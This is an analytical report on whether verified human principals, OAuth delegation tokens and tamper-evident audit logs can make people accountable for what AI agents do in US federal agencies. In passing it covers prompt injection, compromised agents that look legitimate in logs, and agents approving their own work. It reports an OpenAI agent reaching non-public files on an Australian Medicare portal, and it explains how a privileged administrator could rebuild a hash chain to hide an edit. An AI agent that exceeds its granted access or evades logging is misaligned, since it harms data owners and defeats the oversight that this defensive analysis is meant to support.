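# Human accountability for AI agent actions in the US federal government: can audit trails establish responsibility?

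## AI agents in federal agencies, and what accountability requires

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions in other computer systems, with limited human supervision. During 2026, US federal agencies have been giving agents network accounts, access to data and permission to make changes. Some of the agents' mistakes will stop a payment or expose a record, and somebody will have to answer for them. Officials and security specialists usually propose linking every agent to a verified human and keeping an audit trail, a time-ordered record of which identity did what, under which authorisation and with what result.

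Whether that arrangement makes anyone responsible depends partly on the technology, but also on how people behave when software prompts them for approval, what a person must know and control before blame is fair, and federal law about decisions, records and liability.

### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer puts it inside a program that can carry out some of what it writes. Suppose a caseworker types an instruction to find everyone whose reported wages exceed the income limit for a benefit. The program sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, which are functions in other systems, such as a database query, an email service or a form that changes a record. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and gives its inputs. The program runs the call, using whatever credentials someone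 has given it, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses the longer input to produce the next call. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time, cost or steps.

The person sets the goal and the model chooses the steps, which may differ from one run to the next. The steps also depend on what the agent reads along the way, such as an out-of-date wage file or a document in which an attacker has planted text to divert the agent from its task (prompt injection). The database may receive none of this history, only a valid request from an account with permission to make it.

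Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe much the same loop in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards. The paper covers software that can take actions. It excludes models that answer only from their training data and systems that look up documents to improve a written answer.

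### Tools that advise and agents that act

Much of the AI that agencies report using produces analysis or text for an employee to read. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, listed 3,611 AI use cases at 56 agencies for 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists summarising, pattern recognition, prediction and chatbots as leading types. The inventory covers all types of AI and doesn't show how many of the use cases are agents. It also covers 2025, the year before the largest federal experiment with agents.

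The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them more or less daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). In spring 2026, the department added a tool that lets employees build agents with little or no programming. They built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and had run them 1.1 million times by mid-April, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026). Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* gives a more recent figure of more than half a million agents, but the page is sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool.

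These totals are poor evidence of an enormous transfer of authority to software. The Pentagon counts one person using one agent once as a "session", so the average agent had run about eleven times. Many of the most popular agents handle repetitive staff work such as drafting after-action reports, according to TechRadar. A person reads the draft and decides what to do with it. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, is also advisory, and one official there estimates that it saves people about two hours a week.

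Other agents do take actions. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, already had nearly 200 agentic bots running autonomously in September 2026, according to its chief information officer (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). Army Cyber Command is preparing agents for more sensitive work. A task force it set up in April trains them for jobs such as network analyst, first in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and then, over time, inside the Army's part of the Defense Department network. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and that so far none has strayed (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them, and the command plans to loosen the guardrails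 in steps.

The public evidence for civilian agencies is thinner. FedTech's *How Agentic AI in Government Can Transform Federal Operations* (2026) names the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Labor among the users of agents, but a technology reseller publishes the magazine, and sales material tends to use the word "agent" loosely. It is clearer where agencies are heading. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports remarks made at an October 2026 conference by Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture. Rojas said that cuts to staff and contract support had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before it takes effect. He wants agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on.

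Rojas's conference remarks are not department policy, but the pressure they described, fewer people and more software, is not unique to one department. It directly affects who will be available to approve an agent's actions. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposing view and argued for keeping humans in the loop. Phogat said that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. The comparison puts responsibility on whoever hands over the power to act, who may well not be the employee who approves a particular action.

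An AI agent can also go from advising to acting without any change to its software. Robert Malpass, a deputy in the Pentagon's AI office, observed in AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security* that the trust an output deserves may differ between a workflow with human review and one that is "entirely automated". But an agent that only makes recommendations can still effectively decide the outcome if the reviewer approves them without reading them.

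### The official case for a named human and a log

NIST's concept paper is the fullest federal statement of the problem, and it consists largely of questions. Between 5 February and 2 April 2026, NIST asked the public how an organisation should tie an agent's identity to a human identity so that human approvals are meaningful. It also asked how to handle authority when an agent works on someone's behalf, and how to give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. Other questions covered how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to ensure non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that a person cannot credibly deny having authorised an action. For agents, that means a chain of evidence from the action back to a human authorisation.

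The questions drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session on them. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments and takes further ones on a rolling basis, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains; the practical guidelines that the centre promised are still to come. (The "SI" in that title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and which, as Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out, left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.)

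The intelligence agencies have reached a similar conclusion through their work on network security. Their chief information officer, Douglas Cossa, told a conference on 10 August 2026 that agents upset the older principle of giving each user the least access necessary, because security staff now give an agent everything it needs to work independently. Cossa proposes to start with a common identity system. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) describes this as a digital "birth certificate" for agents, people and devices, which would be the basis for rules about what each agent may do. Cossa conceded that the government has no unified identity system across agencies, and planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

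A birth certificate records that an agent exists and where it came from, but it does not by itself make a person responsible for the agent. Other proposals try to do that. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its allied counterparts issued guidance in 2026 that would give every agent a distinct identity with narrow privileges. A commentator in Enterprise Security Tech goes further, concluding that each agent needs a human owner who approves what it can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take. Federal identity guidance already includes similar roles, called sponsor and custodian, and engineers have designed delegation tokens that can attach a person's authority to an agent's request.

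These proposals address real needs. If an agent works under an employee's own password, an investigator cannot tell from the records which of them took an action. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a follow-up to the concept paper, reports that people commonly hand their credentials to agents and warns that the practice leaves gaps in accountability. Investigators also need a durable log to reconstruct the sequence of tool calls that led to a bad result, and a named person so they know whom to ask about it.

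Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, told NIST that when agents fail, organisations must be able to "reconstruct events and assign responsibility", as Kotz summarised their comments. They ask for durable logs and clear attribution for both purposes. Logs are meant for reconstructing events, but assigning responsibility also requires judging what the person knew, what they could have done and how the law applies. Even a perfect log could leave most of these questions open.

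### Accountability and four kinds of responsibility

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a now-standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a supervisor, a court, a congressional committee, or an inspector general, the independent watchdog inside a federal agency.

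Under this definition, an audit trail provides material for the actor's explanation, but even the best trail is not accountability by itself. Someone with standing to ask must read it and question the actor, and the answers must be able to affect what happens next.

The definition also explains why nobody proposes holding the agent itself accountable. An agent can output something that reads like an explanation, and the operators at Army Cyber Command can retrain it or switch it off, as they might repair any tool. But it is hard to see what could penalise software that has no salary, career or reputation to lose, so for practical purposes the actor has to be a person or an organisation. Bovens distinguishes several options, which are to hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or each individual for their own part. Assigning a named human to each agent leans heavily towards individual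 accountability.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency runs an agent that compares wage records overnight. One morning the agent has listed 400 payments for suspension, 30 of them wrongly, because the recipients are still entitled to the money. Official A opens the batch and approves it 40 seconds later. The payments stop, and the log records A's name.

Is A responsible? The word has at least four senses, and the case looks different in each. (The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew most of these distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility*, in 1968.)

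*Causal responsibility* means having helped bring about the result. A's approval was a cause, because the payments would have continued without it. Other causes were the agent's faulty comparison, perhaps an employer's late wage report, and the decision to let the agent assemble batches of 400. Causes in this sense are easy to find, and finding one does not settle whom to blame.

*Role responsibility* comes with a job. If A's duty is to review suspensions, A must answer for the whole batch, including any part A never looked at. A role can make someone answerable for events they did nothing to cause, as a ship's captain answers for the conduct of the crew.

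*Moral responsibility* concerns whether A deserves blame, which depends on what A knew or ought to have known and whether A had a fair chance to do otherwise. An official who approved the batch without proper review to get to lunch is in a different position from one who had thirty more batches waiting and a screen that showed only totals, but both could leave the same log entry.

*Legal responsibility* covers the consequences the law imposes for the event, and on whom. The law may require the agency to restore the 30 payments without penalizing A, or it may expose A to discipline. It imposes liability regardless of fault in some areas and shields plainly careless employees in others.

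People often confuse these senses. When an agency spokesperson says that "a human is responsible for every decision," they may mean only that each decision has an employee's name on it, which is a statement about roles. A reader whose payment has stopped will probably take it as a claim about blame, or a promise that someone will fix the problem.

### The argument in six premises

With the senses apart, the usual answer can be set out as an argument. It starts from an entry in a log and ends with the conclusion that the person in the entry is responsible for what the agent did, in a sense strong enough to justify blaming or penalising that person. To get from one to the other it needs six premises:

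1. The log names the right person.
2. The log is true and complete.
3. The agency keeps the log, and those who need to read it can.
4. The approval reflected a judgement about the action.
5. The person had control over what the agent did.
6. The law attaches consequences to the person's part in it.

Each of these could be false in the benefits case while the entry stayed the same.

The entry might name the wrong person because a colleague used A's open session, or because the agent held A's credentials and approved its own list. Even if A did approve the list, the person who should answer for it may be the manager who decided that one official could approve 400 suspensions at a time.

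A log may correctly record A's name, the time of the approval and the number of payments, but omit what A saw on the screen or which version of the wage file the agent used. An orderly log also does not prove that the agent was behaving as intended. Enterprise Security Tech's account of the 2026 guidance describes compromised agents with excessive permissions that approve payments while "appearing legitimate in audit logs".

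If one of the 30 people appeals eight months later, the agency must still have the record and someone who can interpret it. An agent that checks wage files all night may produce thousands of tool calls, and finding the few that explain one wrong suspension takes skill and time. Log volume is already a concern elsewhere in government. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said at the August conference that future cyber defences cannot depend on people reviewing logs by hand in a crisis. An appeal allows more time for that review than a cyberattack does, but it still requires someone to read the logs.

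The 40 seconds A spent on the batch after opening it average a tenth of a second per payment, too little time to review payments individually. A might still have exercised judgement, either by studying a sample the evening before or by relying on months of accurate batches, which is a judgement of a sort. The log would look the same if A had approved the batch by reflex. NIST acknowledges the general danger in its follow-up post, which says that people who get used to clicking "allow" undermine the accountability their approval was meant to provide. OMB's rules on human oversight are also relevant.

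Control is separate from attention. A could read every line carefully and still have no way to spot the 30 errors if the screen showed the agent's conclusion without the wage records behind it. Perhaps the software allowed A to accept or reject only the whole batch, so that protecting 30 people meant letting 370 improper payments go out. Perhaps A could in theory have stopped the agent, but doing so would have created a backlog that A's supervisor would not tolerate. How much control A had depends on design and staffing decisions that other people made earlier.

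Finally, the law has to attach a consequence to A's approval. If no statute, regulation or contract does so, the forum may question A and disapprove of the answers, but nothing further may happen.

If each of the six premises independently held 90 per cent of the time, an argument that needs all of them would hold only about 53 per cent of the time. Independence is a simplification, since an agency that keeps sloppy logs probably rushes its reviewers too, and nobody has measured the real rates. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. A correct name in a true and surviving record is enough to show that A authorised the batch, which is more than many organisations could show about their agents. Blaming A also requires that A had control and either exercised judgement or was culpable for failing to. Legal consequences can sometimes follow without judgement or control, where they depend only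 on who signed.

A log entry that names A can support accountability even though it doesn't prove A was at fault. It tells the forum whom to question first, and A can then explain the 40 seconds. That questioning is useful if A was in a position to know something. People who know their name will be on a decision also tend to take more care over it, but the prospect of blame improves A's work only if the job leaves A time to do it better.

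## The verified human principal: identity and delegated authority

The argument's first premise is that the log identifies the right person. In the benefits case, the log records that Official A approved 400 suspensions. That entry depends on three separate facts: A was the person who clicked, the software that prepared and carried out the suspensions was the agent on record, and A had given that agent authority for what it did. Agencies need different technology to verify each fact, and an agency that verifies one very well may not verify the others at all.

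An agent's human principal is the person on whose behalf and under whose authority it acts. Officials who ask for a "verified" principal want someone to have checked that person's identity and linked it to the agent.

### Who the person is

The federal government is good at identifying its own staff. A 2004 presidential directive requires agencies to give employees and contractors a standard credential, the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card. Before issuing one, an agency checks the person's documents, takes fingerprints and runs a background check. The card's chip holds cryptographic keys that work only with the holder's PIN. In OMB memorandum M-19-17, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management*, Vought (2019) told agencies to use the card's digital signature function and to make the card the main way for staff to log in.

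If A logs in with the card at 8:55, that is strong evidence that A was at the computer then. It is weaker evidence that A was there at 9:10, when the session is still open and a colleague may have sat down. An agency can get stronger evidence by having A sign each approval with the card, because the signature key requires the PIN every time. Such a signature is much harder for A to disown than a click. But it is evidence of A's involvement only at the moment of signing, and the agent may have worked for hours beforehand and may continue afterwards.

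### Which agent acted

In M-19-17, Vought also told agencies to manage the digital identities of automated tools, including AI, so that each one is "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed", and to have ways to issue and revoke their credentials. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or military command, so some of the military's AI agents may fall outside it. OMB encourages the owners of these systems to follow it anyway.

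The memorandum sets a goal without explaining how to reach it. The practical advice is in the General Services Administration's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), non-binding guidance that the agency wrote with a committee of federal security officers and last revised in April 2025. A "digital worker" is software that performs a task much as a human user would and makes some of the decisions itself, so the term includes both AI agents and simpler bots.

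The playbook responds to confusion over how to set up accounts for bots, which began well before the current agents. Some agencies put bots through the new-employee process, which asks for details such as workstation location. Others ran them on service or group accounts because the project team couldn't get individual ones. If five bots and two administrators share an account, a log entry for that account could refer to any of the seven.

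Under the playbook, a digital worker gets its own identity and a record that names a sponsor and a custodian. The sponsor is a federal employee who is accountable for the worker's compliance. The sponsor also appoints the custodian, oversees who has access to the worker and answers questions about it from agency leaders or other government bodies. The custodian, who may be a contractor, runs the worker from day to day, which includes changing its passwords or keys, maintaining its access, overseeing any retraining of the model and monitoring its inputs and outputs. Both must acknowledge their responsibility at the start and again every year, or every six months for the riskiest workers. For the riskiest workers, the playbook also suggests a sponsor at the level of chief information officer.

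Neither the sponsor nor the custodian has to be the person who approves the agent's actions. In the playbook's example, a hospital agent diagnoses patients. An information security manager signs as its sponsor and a contractor serves as custodian, but the record has no field for the doctor who would use the diagnosis. The benefits agent's record would probably list a senior IT official and a contractor, but not A.

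So "the right person" is ambiguous. An investigator should ask the sponsor why the agent could reach the wage records, and ask A about the approval. The manager who set the batch size might appear in neither record. The playbook has a field for the responsible organisation, but makes it optional.

A sponsor who signs an acknowledgement twice a year cannot claim not to have known that the job was theirs, so the signature is good evidence of role responsibility. It does little to show that the sponsor knows what the agent has been doing. The custodian is closer to the work but could hardly follow each action. ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a guide by a working group of federal officials and identity vendors, estimates that 1,000 agents could generate 7.4 million authentication events a day, or 7,400 each. The playbook's target for a custodian's workload is less than five hours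 a week. Even a custodian with only one agent would have about a third of a second per event. The playbook sensibly recommends automated monitoring, so a custodian mostly sees what the software flags.

### How the playbook scores an agent

In its playbook, the General Services Administration recommends a sponsor for only some digital workers. An agency first scores the worker on six factors and adds up the points. A total of up to 35 is "low", 36 to 55 "moderate", 56 to 90 "high" and anything above 90 "critical". Agencies may decide that a low-scoring worker needs no identity of its own, in which case the playbook requires neither a sponsor nor a custodian.

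The table gives scores for the benefits agent and for a hypothetical back-office agent that tidies up internal records containing no personal data.

| Factor | Benefits agent, A approves | Benefits agent, no approval | Back-office agent, attended and reviewed | Back-office agent, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a human attending | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Most sensitive data it can reach | 55 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
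| Network access | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Impact of its output | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Account privileges | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acts on its own findings | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **110** | **115** | **30** | **45** |
| **Level** | critical | critical | low | moderate |

Half of the benefits agent's 110 points come from its access to personal data. The 25 points for the impact of its output are debatable, because that score is for non-critical effects outside the agency. An agency whose main business is paying benefits might reasonably call those effects critical and give 90 points instead. The agent would be in the top level either way.

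Taking A out of the process adds five points but changes neither the level nor the sponsor's duties. Attendance and human review together account for at most 20 of the 250 points available, or 8 per cent. They change the level only when an agent is already near a boundary, like the back-office agent, which moves from low to moderate when people stop attending it and reviewing its work. The playbook gives a real example just below that boundary. An agent that gathered public COVID-19 data for a map ran unattended and scored 35, so it needed no identity. If it had acted on its findings after human review, it would have scored 40 and needed a sponsor.

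This weighting makes sense for security. An agent that can't reach anything sensitive can do only limited damage however freely it acts, and one with access to health records is dangerous even under supervision, because someone might steal its credentials. The weighting makes much less sense for accountability. While A approves each batch, there are at least three people to question. Without A, the sponsor and the custodian are the only named people left, and the agent makes decisions that a person used to make. One would expect the sponsor's duties to grow then, but under the playbook they don't. Agencies could fix this themselves by adjusting the levels. The scoring dates from 2021, when most digital workers followed a script and autonomy was a smaller concern.

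### What authority passed between them

An agent with its own identity can log in as itself, but that identity does not establish whom it is working for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. An authenticated agent can still lack the right to suspend payments on A's behalf.

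The usual technology for passing authority to software is OAuth, the framework behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. An authorisation server issues the app a token, so the user doesn't give the app a password. The token is a short signed statement that typically specifies what the app may do and until when, and the app presents it to other systems.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends this to software that calls further systems for a user. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates a user, it receives some of the user's rights, and the system it calls cannot tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the system can identify it as acting for the user.

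To get a token, the agent sends the authorisation server a token that represents A, called the subject token in the standard. For delegation, it also sends an actor token that represents itself. The server checks what it receives and can look in A's token for a list of who may act for A. It then issues a new token for the target system. Without an actor token, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the server's settings determine whether the new one identifies both A and the agent.

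In the benefits case, the contents of a delegation token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "agency-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "exp": 1796461200,
  "scope": "suspend:batch-0412",
  "sub": "official-a",
  "act": { "sub": "wage-agent-07" }
}
```

The "iss" line identifies the server that issued the token, "aud" the system that should accept it, "exp" the time it expires and "scope" what it permits. The subject, "sub", is A, and "act" identifies the agent using A's authority. Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token. The payment system would still accept it and would log A as having suspended the payments.

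*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that systems today often log an agent's calls exactly as if the user had made them. If the token identifies both the user and the agent, the log can show who gave the authority and which agent used it. ATARC's statement that OAuth can't distinguish agents from humans in audit trails is fair for plain OAuth but too broad, because the "act" claim was designed to make this distinction. Within a single organisation, the obstacle is mostly getting systems to issue such tokens and log their contents.

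A delegation token still does not show whether A decided on the suspensions. Delegation in contract law transfers duties, as *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out, but an OAuth token transfers only access. A can let the agent suspend payments, but the duty to suspend the correct ones has to stay with A or the agency.

It may also be unclear whose name belongs in the subject line. The benefits agent compares wage records at night, when A is asleep. If it uses only its own authority for that, its tokens will contain no human name, and the only link to a person will be the sponsor in its identity record. It would use A's authority only the next morning, when A gives approval. The agency could instead have A authorise the whole night's work in advance, since the standard lets an agent renew tokens while the user is away. The log would then look more complete because A's name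 would be on thousands of queries, even though A would know nothing about them.

Teams are harder still because the subject field holds only one identity. South found no widely used protocol for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If five caseworkers give instructions to one agent in a group chat, someone has to choose whose authority the agent uses.

### A chain of three agents

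Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. Suppose the agency splits the benefits agent into three. A asks a coordinating agent to process the batch. The coordinator hands the suspensions to a case agent, which checks each person's file and then calls a payment agent to stop the payment.

The authority should narrow at each step. A can read wage records and case files and can suspend or restore any payment in the region. The coordinator needs only to read the records for this batch and suspend payments in it. The case agent does not need the wage records if the coordinator has already compared them. The payment agent needs permission only to suspend one particular payment within the next minute. If an attacker has planted instructions in one of the files, the payment agent can then make at most one wrong suspension.

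Ibrahim and Li treat this narrowing as a requirement for agents, as does ATARC. Token exchange allows it but doesn't enforce it, because the authorisation server sets the scope of each new token. Newer token formats let an agent add restrictions itself before passing a token on, and cryptography prevents the next agent from removing them. This guarantees only that later agents can't widen the scope. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that a language model may have chosen the scope in the first place, and that cryptography can't show whether it chose well. They also warn that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. An agent that may read a case file doesn't thereby have permission to send it to an outside service for analysis.

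If every step works, the payment system receives a token with the whole chain in it:

```
{
  "sub": "official-a",
  "scope": "suspend:payment-0217",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "case-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "coordinator-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the agent making the request, and the earlier agents are nested inside it, with the oldest deepest. An investigator could follow this chain from payment 217 back to A.

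The chain of delegation can break in several places. The case agent might request a token without presenting its own credential, in which case the next system could see only A. Or the coordinator might pass its token along unchanged, making the case agent's calls look like the coordinator's. The last step is particularly vulnerable in government, where the payment system may be decades old and unable to read these tokens. South describes gateways that accept a modern token and swap it for the simple key that an older system uses. The old system's log would then show only the gateway's key, and an investigator would have to look for the names in the gateway's log, if the gateway keeps one.

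In the standard, Jones and colleagues specify that earlier agents in the chain are "informational only" and that a system must not consider them when it decides whether to grant access. The payment system therefore can't refuse a request on the grounds that the list shows an untrusted agent two steps earlier. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard also has no common rules for preserving or validating the path from one exchange to the next. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token or to classify each actor's entity type. Both documents are drafts that propose fixes, and agencies can't yet rely on other organisations to have adopted them. If the wage data comes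 from a state government's agent, the agency and the state would have to agree on their own arrangement.

Surapani and colleagues describe five layers of authority: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools they call. Even when the chain is intact, the sample token includes the user and the agents but not the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and set the batch size. It also does not record which of the three agents caused a mistake. If the coordinator misread a wage file, the token for payment 217 would be identical to the token for a correct suspension.

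Withdrawing authority along a chain is difficult too. Suppose A spots the problem at 9:05 and cancels the coordinator's access. Token exchange does not tightly link an old token to the one issued from it, so the payment agent's token may keep working until it expires. Short lifetimes help, and South suggests limiting how many operations a token allows, but neither would undo the suspensions already made.

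Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a human, keep those actions within the authority that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. They don't give a percentage, and documented deployments may not be typical. But agencies should probably not assume that a product with "agent identity" in its name supports all three.

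### Shared credentials and borrowed accounts

None of this works unless the agent uses its own credentials. Besides shared passwords, NIST describes developers who give agents static API keys, which are long-lived codes that give access to a service to anyone who presents them. Such a key proves only that the caller has it. People leave copies in configuration files and logs, so the caller might be the agent, its developer or a thief.

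Another shortcut is to run an agent on an employee's own computer under the employee's own account, which is convenient and which many developers prefer. The agent then has all of the employee's access, and NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation. A PIV card does not prevent this, because if the employee logs in with the card and then starts an agent on the same machine, the agent can work inside the open session. The log would show the agent's actions as coming from a card-verified session, which makes the wrong attribution more convincing than a password login would.

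When A and the agent share credentials, A can later blame the agent for suspensions A approved, and may have no way to prove it if the agent approved its own list. An investigator might work out who acted from the timing, since a person can't open 400 files in three seconds, or from traces of the agent on A's laptop. That is harder with agents that operate a web browser as a person would, whose actions South considers nearly impossible to tell from the user's.

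Technical controls can make credentials harder to share or steal. The General Services Administration rules out shared service account credentials for digital workers and, from the "high" level upwards, calls for keys to be kept in hardware they can't be copied from. NIST recommends short-lived tokens and a method that requires the sender to prove possession of a private key, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. But people often share credentials because the proper route is slow or closed to them, as it was for the project teams that put bots on group accounts. If an agency takes two months to enrol an agent, some agents will probably end up running on employees' accounts.

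### Agents that nobody enrolled

Sponsors and delegation tokens cover only the agents that an agency knows about, and even those are difficult to cover when there are so many. If each of the roughly 103,000 agents that Defense Department staff built in spring 2026 needed a sponsor and a custodian under the playbook's annual schedule, the department would have to collect about 206,000 acknowledgements a year. Many of those agents might score low enough to need neither, but someone would still have to score them, and rescore them when their builders gave them new tools.

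An agency has no such record for other people's agents. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

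OpenAI's agent used no private account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statements and the Guardian's reporting. The Australian agency therefore had no account holder to look up. It had never enrolled the agent, so it had no sponsor to call, and nobody there had delegated any authority to the agent.

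The attribution came from OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, the company found the activity in mid-August while reviewing its earlier training and testing, and emailed a public inbox at the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this took too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The email established which company's model was involved, but finding the employee who set the task, or who should have been monitoring it, would have required OpenAI's internal records, which a foreign government has no automatic right to see.

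Sponsor schemes weren't designed to stop intruders, so it would be unfair to count this as their failure. Enrolment can help a little on an internal network, because once every legitimate agent has an identity, traffic without one stands out. A public website doesn't have that advantage, since it has to admit anonymous visitors. South describes the Web Bot Auth proposal, under which companies that run agents would sign their agents' web requests. If OpenAI had signed its agent's traffic in June, the Australians might have identified the operator from their own logs. But signing is voluntary, and an operator with something to hide wouldn't do it.

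## What an audit trail can and cannot prove

Suppose the agency has got identity right, so that the log names the agent that suspended the payments and the official who approved them. The argument's second premise is that the log is also true and complete. That takes four separate properties:

- Integrity: nobody has changed or removed an entry since the software wrote it.
- Completeness: every relevant action has an entry.
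- Accuracy at entry: what the software wrote was correct when it wrote it.
- Explanatory value: an investigator can use the record to work out why the action happened.

Cryptography can secure the first and help with the second. It does not help with the other two, so a log can pass every cryptographic check and still mislead readers about them.

### What an entry should contain

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a draft about agent identity. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) requires each deployment to record at least seven things:

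- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the person or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the action requested, and whether the system allowed it
- the time, and an identifier that links related entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, with the cause

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this minimum leaves out the action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met the minimum could show that A's agent suspended a payment without showing whose payment it was.

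*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a fuller record with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, the human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the data the agent had drawn on, the software versions and the chain of delegation. The approval part includes the prompt the approver saw, which most logs omit.

With those parts, the benefits agent's entry for one of the 30 wrong suspensions might be:

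```
{
  "entry": 48213,
  "time": "2026-12-05T08:58:43Z",
  "request": "batch-0412/0217",
  "agent": "wage-agent-07",
  "software": "model 5.1, instructions v12",
  "on_behalf_of": "official-a",
  "proposed": "suspend_payment(0217)",
  "policy_check": "income-limit rule v9: allow",
  "approval": {
    "by": "official-a",
    "covers": "batch-0412, 400 payments",
    "opened": "08:58:00Z",
    "approved": "08:58:40Z",
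    "screen_shown": "totals only"
  },
  "executed": "suspend_payment(0217)",
  "effect": "payment suspended",
  "data_used": "wage file, sha256 b71e...09",
  "stated_reason": "wages of $2,310 exceed limit of $1,950",
  "previous_hash": "5ac0...e2",
  "hash": "91d4...7b"
}
```

Suppose the employer had cut the recipient's hours in October but submitted the corrected wages two days too late. The wage file the agent read did contain $2,310, so the entry correctly describes what the software did, even though the agency still owed the payment.

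This is a good entry by current standards. An investigator could see that A had the batch open for 40 seconds and that the screen showed only totals, and would know which version of the wage file to look for. The entry is also full of personal data, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete agent log itself becomes a high-value target.

### How tamper evidence works

The last two lines of the entry let a reader detect later changes. They depend on a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always produces the same output, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

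In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i)

Here m_i is the content of entry i, h_(i-1) is the previous entry's hash, H is the hash function, and "||" joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose an administrator wants to hide the suspension of payment 217 and changes the effect in entry 48,213 to "no action". Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash will get a result that doesn't match the stored one. The administrator can overwrite the stored hash too. But the software used the old hash to compute the hash of entry 48,214, so that entry now fails the check, and fixing it breaks entry 48,215. To hide the edit, the administrator has to recompute every hash from entry 48,213 to the end of the log.

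Rebuilding the chain is easy. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds per entry for their recorder. At that rate, rebuilding a million entries takes under a minute, and the rebuilt chain is internally consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, acknowledges that if someone with enough privileges rewrites the whole table of its own audit log, only a hash stored elsewhere will expose the change.

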